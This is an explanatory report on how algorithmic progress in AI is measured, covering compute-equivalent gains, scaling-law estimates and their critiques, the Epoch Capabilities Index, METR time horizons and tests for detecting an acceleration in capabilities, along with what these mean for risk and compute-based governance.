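# Algorithmic progress in AI: how it is measured, what benchmarks show, and what it means for risk and governance

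## What algorithmic progress is and how it could raise risk

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation that developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. Better algorithms, data and training methods all contribute to it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the term "software progress" in its newsletter because better data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms do.

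Algorithmic progress matters for AI safety because computation is one of the few inputs to AI that outsiders can measure. Forecasts of when a dangerous capability will appear, estimates of who could afford it, and laws that place duties on developers above a set amount of training compute all rely on assumptions about how much computation a capability takes. If that amount falls severalfold each year, those assumptions soon go out of date.

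### Compute, training and scaling laws

General-purpose AI models are neural networks, which use large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from a very large amount of text, images or other data. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it on worked examples of a task or by rewarding correct answers. Running the finished model is called inference.

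Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run. To estimate it for language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

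More compute generally yields better models, and it does so regularly enough for researchers to fit a formula to the relationship. Such a formula is a scaling law. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the training data grow, so the loss falls, but each further reduction requires a larger increase in scale than the last. Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also warn that it is an observed regularity that could break down at larger scales, and that it predicts technical error rather than usefulness.

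Researchers measure usefulness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy on the standard test in the early 2000s, so a better method now barely raises the score. Once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between them or show how much compute a further improvement has saved.

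### Turning improvements into compute

A gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a slightly lower loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed training compute as the common unit. Starting with a model trained by the old method with compute C, a researcher applies the new method at the same compute, records the higher score, and estimates the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to reach it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5. Both models have to make the best use of their compute; otherwise the figure partly reflects a badly trained comparison model.

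Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the training compute. Suppose a developer has been training models with 10²⁴ FLOP and finds a method that needs only half the compute for the same result, a gain of 2. If the developer also triples its training compute to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The old method would have needed that much compute, six times the original amount, to produce as good a model.

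*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies the growth in compute for notable training runs, about 4.5 times a year, by the gain in efficiency, about 3 times a year, to estimate roughly that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. By this estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to 1 million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which was released about four years earlier.

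A single multiplier accurately describes the gain from a new method only if the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some methods do not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as varying with the compute used, and attributes much of the measured progress to growing compute budgets rather than to a steady supply of inventions. A figure for effective compute therefore needs a stated reference method and scale.

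### The same capability, on which test?

A technique's compute-equivalent gain also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen techniques that developers apply after the main training run, and the same technique often produced very different gains on different tests. InstructGPT, an OpenAI method that trains a model on human examples and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and none on many. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text produced a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics. The team took its data from other researchers' experiments and had limited confidence in each estimate, but measurement error alone can't easily explain a spread from no gain to thousands.

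*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the choice of accuracy level can also change the estimated time for the compute requirement to halve, by as much as tenfold in image recognition. The essay distinguishes two quantities that people often treat as the same. One is how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match the models of 2024. The other is how much less compute the methods of 2024 would need to match the models of 2020. They are equal only if the saving is the same at small and large scales.

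These gains are all savings in training compute, and a method that reduces training compute can increase the compute needed to run the model. One technique in the Davidson survey has a model write 100 candidate answers and a second model pick the best. The extra training took about 0.05% of the compute of the original run and the gain on a mathematics benchmark was above 26, but each answer then took some 200 times the compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, compared two models from the Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to use because it generated many more tokens before it answered. That extra cost may hardly matter to someone who wants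 to carry out a dangerous task once, but it can decide whether a product is viable for a company that serves millions of users.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Frontier progress is algorithmic progress that lets the leading developers reach capabilities no model had before. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had. The two can move at different speeds, and an estimate of one is weak evidence about the other.

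Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder because, as MIRI explains, it involves a counterfactual. To know how much new methods have multiplied effective compute since 2012, a researcher would have to know how good a model someone could have built in 2012 with a much larger budget, and nobody built one. Researchers usually train a series of smaller models with the old methods instead, then extrapolate with a scaling law.

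Developers who follow the leaders know that a capability is achievable, and they can learn from the model that achieved it. The clearest example is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone, so distillation saves compute only for developers who come later. It cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires an existing teacher, but it can speed up the spread of capabilities. Distillation also doesn't fit neatly with the idea of effective compute. If the largest run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation may reproduce that model with far less, but it will not enable another 10²⁵ FLOP run to produce a better one.

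Secrecy favours the leading companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. An improvement that one company keeps secret advances the frontier of AI capabilities but does little for other developers until it leaks or another team rediscovers it.

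### How efficiency could raise risk

Three claims connect cheaper capability with greater danger. Each can be true or false independently of the others.

Algorithmic progress could raise risk by helping the leading developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, helping to design biological weapons, or evading human control. When efficiency improves, a fixed budget buys a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Large developers have the biggest budgets, so they will usually be the first to cross any given threshold. Only frontier progress supports this claim directly, so a fast rate of catch-up would not be enough to establish it. The claim also requires that benchmark gains carry over to the dangerous task itself, but some abilities have appeared abruptly while average scores rose smoothly.

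Another claim is that many more actors will be able to afford the capability later. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In their example, a large investor trains the first model with some capability. After further improvements, a mid-sized company can afford to train one, and eventually an individual can. By then the large investor has stronger models, which it could use for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before weaker models exploit them. This may fail in biology, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. The access effect depends on catch-up progress and on access to the methods, data and skilled staff. Capabilities can also spread without any gain in training efficiency, when a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. Post-training techniques then let people who could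 never afford the original training run extend what the model can do.

The remaining claim is that AI systems that do research will speed up the progress that produced them. Better systems would find more efficient methods, and those methods would yield still better systems, or more copies on the same hardware, which would in turn find further methods. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much efficiency each round of research adds and on whether there is enough computing power for experiments and large training runs. The Epoch AI newsletter leans towards the view that computing power is a strong bottleneck, but leaves considerable room for disagreement. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years of progress would be compressed into two, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%.

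Efficiency also has large benefits. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. On the trends they cite, cheaper chips would have cut the cost about fourfold over those years and better algorithms about fortyfold, which together account for most of the drop. Lower costs bring in research groups and individuals, whose interests are more varied than those of commercial developers, so the technology is put to more varied uses. Safety research should become cheaper too, because a university team can train and analyse a model that only a large company could have afforded a few years earlier.

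### A starting figure for the rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. That range rests on one study, which covers only pre-training. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval was around 5 to 14 months, or yearly factors of about 5.3 to 1.8. For catch-up progress in models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year, so the report's range is only a starting point.

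Even within the official range, the practical difference is large. If a model costs $100 million to train and hardware prices stay constant, the cost of matching it falls to $1 million in about six and a half years when algorithms improve by a factor of 2 each year, and in about two and a half years when they improve by a factor of 6.

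## Estimates reconstructed from published results, 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress come from three studies published between 2020 and 2024. Each used existing models to estimate how much compute newer methods had saved. The earliest measured the compute needed to reach one level of accuracy. The other two fitted statistical models to many published results. That approach covers much more of the field, but it relies on assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data.

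### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell over time. They took that level from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The AlexNet they trained reached 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of pictures. They then trained open-source versions of later networks and calculated the compute each needed to match that accuracy, multiplying the FLOP per training image by the number of images per epoch (one pass through the data) and by the number of epochs.

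The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half the FLOP per epoch. GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but about 2.6 times as many FLOP per epoch, so its overall gain was 4.3-fold.

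Small choices about training changed these numbers considerably. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that reduces the size of training adjustments over time, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The result measures only catch-up progress, and they thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they observed.

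In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) avoided relying on a single accuracy level. They fitted a formula, modelled on scaling laws, that related performance to compute, data and time across more than a hundred image classifiers. They estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier estimate of 16. They attributed about 45% of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

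### A scaling law with time in it

Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had all the information they needed: a publication date, a parameter count, a training-set size and a score on at least one of three standard text collections. These were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank. They left out models that used distillation or any of several other techniques because they expected these models to scale differently. In the main analysis, they also kept no more than three models from any one paper.

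In the scaling law L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, Ho and colleagues treated algorithmic progress as if it made the number of parameters N and the training data D larger. A model published in a later year behaves like an older model with more parameters and more data than it really has. With these "effective" quantities in place of the real ones, the formula becomes:

L = E + (A/Nᵅ) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/Dᵝ) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

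Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b determine how quickly the two error terms shrink over time when N and D are fixed. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, including the exponents α and β, which determine how strongly extra parameters and extra data reduce the loss.

The rate of progress depends on ratios of these constants. Effective data grow at a rate of b/β a year, so they double every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Effective parameters double every (α/a) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. In the published fit, β is 0.030 and b is 0.038, so effective data double about every 6.6 months. The estimate of a is almost exactly zero, so nearly all the measured progress appears as better use of data.

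That split is fragile. When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, higher estimates of a went with lower estimates of b, though their combined effect was much steadier. One of the paper's authors later wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

### Choosing the formula

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula. Some gave each benchmark its own constants or exponents, some allowed efficiency to improve only for parameters or only for data, and others let the exponents change over time. To choose between them, the team used leave-one-out cross-validation, a test on which formulas that merely fit the noise in the data do badly. They removed one language model from the data, fitted the formula to the rest and compared its prediction of the missing model's loss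 with the real value, then repeated this for the other models.

They preferred a version in which A and B differ between benchmarks but the exponents and rates of progress are the same for all three. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. Another version predicted slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate for each benchmark.

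Versions with changing exponents did almost as well, typically accounting for 88% to 91% of the variation, so the cross-validation gives only weak grounds for preferring fixed exponents. The case for summarising progress in a single yearly rate is equally weak, because changing exponents would make the saving from a new method depend on the size of the training run.

### The rate and its uncertainty

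The central estimate of one halving about every 8 months is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months comes from the abstract of the Ho and colleagues preprint of March 2024. The abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a wider one, 2 to 22 months at 90%. These two intervals describe different things. The preprint's comes from the preferred formula alone, while the conference version's comes from pooling the estimates of many formulas. The full results, in months per halving, allow a fairer comparison:

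| Estimate | Preprint, 95% interval | Conference version, 95% interval | Conference version, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The preprint already contained a wide pooled interval, but not in its abstract. For the conference version, the team corrected errors in the data, which changed the results only modestly, and pooled the estimates differently. The preprint combined the ten variants that predicted best, several of which could share the same basic structure. The conference version combined the best variant of each structure, which captured more of the disagreement between structures.

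A later table in the Epoch AI newsletter gives a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. The table apparently restates the conference paper's interval as yearly factors, with a different confidence level, since a halving every 22 months is a factor of about 1.5 a year and a halving every 2 months is a factor of 64. The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* matches the preprint's narrower interval, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which formula is right.

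The fast end of the wide interval deserves little weight. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of it, and a cruder check suggests slower progress. They looked for later models that matched the loss of two earlier ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and recorded how much compute each had used. On this measure, the compute needed halved every 12 months for Megatron-LM and every 17 months for ALiBi. In the preprint, the same check had given 15 months for Megatron-LM and 6 months for GPT-2. With so few models at each level of loss, the choice of reference model can more than double the estimated halving time.

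The estimated rate also depends heavily on how training data is defined, a decision made before any fitting begins. The main analysis counts the text in the training set once, however many times the model passes over it. The team had good reason to choose this definition, since repeated passes bring diminishing returns and some papers reported hundreds of them. But when the team counted every pass, the central estimate fell to about 3 months, and one version of this test showed no statistically significant progress.

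Published scores can improve for reasons other than better algorithms. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and the fitted formula implies that a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by about 10%. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, other researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set while keeping its size the same. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59, as much as nearly four years of progress at that rate. Ho and colleagues expect this effect to distort results for only a small number of models, but their formula generally cannot separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Models can also improve by using more of the preceding text, known as longer context. The resulting reduction in loss may be 10% to 60% as large as the reduction they attribute to algorithms.

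### What the 22,000-fold gain covers

Ho and colleagues also extended their trend from 2014, when the earliest model with known training compute appeared, to 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times. At the pooled rate of one halving every 7.5 months, those nine years contain 14.4 halvings, or a gain of about 21,600 times. Some later papers give the 22,000 figure as the total for 2012 to 2023, the years the data span. Eleven years at one halving every 8 months would have given about 93,000 times.

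The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000 times. The total is also extremely sensitive to the rate, because any error compounds over nine years. If the saving doubled every 22.5 months, the slow end of the 90% interval, the gain would be only about 28-fold.

Older designs such as the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one step at a time, can be more efficient than modern ones in small training runs, and some modern techniques may bring little benefit until the run is large. The paper therefore reports no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce the gain by training models with old and new methods.

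### Compute against algorithms

Ho and colleagues use an estimate that physical compute for training grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Measured in doublings, a little under two-thirds of the increase came from physical compute and the rest from algorithms.

The team divided the credit more carefully using Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. The effect of a larger model depends on whether the data have already grown and the methods have already improved, so the calculation averages how much each change reduces the predicted perplexity across every order in which the changes could have happened. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models account for 50% of the improvement, more data for 26% and more efficient use of data for 24%.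 Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, greater efficiency accounts for only 7%. Across all the comparisons, the team attributes 60% to 95% of the gains to scale and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

Algorithms' share of performance gains can fall even if algorithmic progress does not slow down. Ho and colleagues compared rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 and usually found slightly faster progress afterwards, although their test was too weak to rule out modest changes in either direction. They think the share more likely fell because spending on compute grew faster than algorithmic efficiency.

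They could isolate the effect of one invention, the transformer, the network design that replaced LSTMs and now underlies most language models. They added a term to the formula that lowers the predicted loss for transformers by a fixed proportion. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 over older designs, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. This equals about two years of progress at the average rate. They consider experiments a better method than their own for measuring smaller contributions.

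### Whitfill's objection

Methods improved at the same time as training runs grew, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their contributions hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a more specific problem. The formula assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. For 2025, this would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory were all equally efficient. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how far a developer's methods are above or below the average for the year. To keep the algebra short, he sets aside the error due to model size and the error that scaling cannot remove (E). In logarithms, the formula is then:

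ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

A researcher can look up the loss, the amount of data and the year, but not ε. ε is probably related to the amount of data, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in small experiments. Leaving ε out is therefore likely to shift the average result as well as add noise.

Suppose the developers with the most data also have the best methods, perhaps because those with strong data-engineering teams also tend to have good algorithms. Both advantages improve their models, but the regression includes only data. The estimate of β therefore includes the effect of the better methods and is too high. Since the rate of progress is b/β, the estimated rate is too low.

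Developers with better methods might instead use less data. A developer that leads the market with a modest training set may have little reason to enlarge it, while weaker competitors use more data to keep up. Extra data would then look less useful than it is, so the estimate of β would be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible and does not claim to know which is more common.

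He simulated the effect using the actual dates and training-set sizes from the Ho study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

Whitfill compares two estimates of β to assess the effect of selection in the real data. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, which rules out selection, but the preprint's estimate was about 0.04. If selection explains the gap, the published rate is about nine times too high. The halving time would then be about 6 years instead of 8 months, and efficiency would grow by only about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many other reasons.

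Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and proposed one explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Within that range, the scaling law with the steeper exponent looks much like an earlier one from 2020, whose compute exponent of about 0.05 was close to theirs, so their data may be unable to distinguish the two laws. They also set E to zero in the main formula, which could flatten the exponents. They found little change when they restored E, but this was a weak test because the fit in the conference version put E at about zero for WikiText-103.

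Whitfill's own algebra also suggests that selection cannot explain the whole gap. Selection strong enough to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04 would have inflated b as well. With the preprint's value for b, the true rate of progress could be above zero only if training sets had grown by less than about 12% a year, or less than threefold in nine years. They almost certainly grew faster than 12% a year, because compute, which is proportional to parameters times data, grew about a million-fold. This calculation uses the simplified formula, but it makes the full ninefold correction hard to accept. A smaller overestimate is still possible, as is an underestimate.

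One of the Ho study's authors replied in the Epoch AI newsletter, calling the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreeing that the assumption of equal methods was clearly false. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but correcting it changed the numbers very little. The author still believes that efficiency improves several-fold each year, partly because different approaches all suggest that such rates are possible. The agreement among these approaches is weaker support than it appears, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate drawn from the models that developers chose to build. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, researchers could look for an event that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods.

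## How benchmark scores are combined into long-run measures of capability

The reconstructions for language models up to 2023 measured progress by the loss on ordinary text, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. Benchmarks are a better guide, but each one can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability, because it is too hard for weaker models and too easy for stronger ones. For example, GPT-2 and the weaker GPT model before it would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Most recent benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so a chart of any single one covers only a short stretch of progress.

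### Joining the benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 38 benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study of language models, wrote the paper with others at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. If enough models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard one is, so the researchers can compare a model that took only the easy test with a model that took only the hard one.

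The formula resembles one that psychologists use to score exams:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

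Take four models with capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two benchmarks that both have a slope of 2:

| Capability of the model | Score at difficulty 1.5 | Score at difficulty 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 99% | 73% |

Each model is one unit better than the last, but on the easier benchmark the gains shrink from 46 percentage points to 22 and then to 4. Someone who followed only that benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped. On the harder benchmark the gains grow, and the formula accounts for both patterns with the same one-unit improvements.

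Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The formula includes neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

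The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving them all while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions the same. To settle on one version, the team gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense sentence completion, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore get half of WinoGrande right. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but this doesn't make GPT-5 66% more capable, because the ratio would be different if the team had put the zero elsewhere.

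On this scale, the score of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain and probably too high, because few models have done well enough on them to show the capability level at which scores start to rise.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. It scales the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Globaia, a website that charts the index, later counted more than fifty. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it keeps older tests so that weaker models also get precise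 scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be scored. Separate indices cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a new benchmark can change the score of an old model that nobody has tested again. GPT-4 had a score of 126.2 in the data of 1 September 2026. In the later version that Globaia charted, it had 122 and the best model had 174. Subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another would therefore give a misleading gain. These values all come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

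| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals are too wide to make close rankings reliable. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.6, less than a point below Claude Fable 5, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The 36-point rise since GPT-4 is far larger than the uncertainty in either score.

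### METR's time horizon

An index score has no meaning outside the index. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

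To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's horizon. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that this is nearly the same formula as the Epoch index uses, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. If a model has a horizon of one hour and its log-odds of success fall by 0.7 each time the task doubles in length, it will complete about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

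METR's first estimate, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, was that horizons doubled about every 7 months. The original report also raised the possibility of a doubling every 3 to 5 months from 2024 onwards, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, notes that this rested on only six data points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went:

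| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

Trends over shorter spans are based on fewer models. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version, partly because some were no longer available, though the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. METR has since corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling, so the fastest of these trends should now be slightly slower. METR adds that modelling choices affect its results more as models approach the limit of its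 tasks.

Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, which depends on how skilled those people are. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired when both did tasks from maintaining METR's code. If every task took ten times as long, all the horizons would be ten times longer, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would change only if the choice of people affected the times for long and short tasks by different factors.

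### How well the two measures agree

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability score could predict METR's horizons. They fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and kept the rest for testing. The score predicted the horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon.

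The fitted line gives a horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, or about three hours for GPT-5. The frontier advances by 0.55 units of C a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so horizons double about every 4 months. This is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time for models from 2023 onwards.

METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks, so the agreement between the two measures isn't circular. But the R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two quantities that rise steadily over time will correlate. Both measures also draw heavily on programming and technical problems. The result supports using one to estimate the other for similar tasks, but it can't show that either measures ability in areas such as persuasion or laboratory work.

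### Testing for a sudden speed-up

A long series could also help reveal whether AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, since capabilities should then start to rise faster. Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect such a change. They simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to grow faster and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then generated scores from both. They fitted their formula to these scores and drew a line with one bend through the capabilities of the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line was steeper after the bend by more than a set ratio.

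With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected a doubling of pace within 2 to 3 months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was not much easier to detect than a doubling.

The method also produced many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observations. If someone monitored 100 periods, the pace really doubled in 10 of them, and the method caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other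 evidence.

They then ran the method on the real data and found a bend in spring 2024 (April in the paper's text, March in a chart caption). The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. This was just below the team's threshold of a doubling, so the method would not have raised an alarm.

Epoch AI later found a similar change in the index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024, and its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after. The data start in December 2021, but Epoch AI advises caution about values from before 2023. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024.

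The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted later results. For the general index, METR's horizons and a separate mathematics index, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

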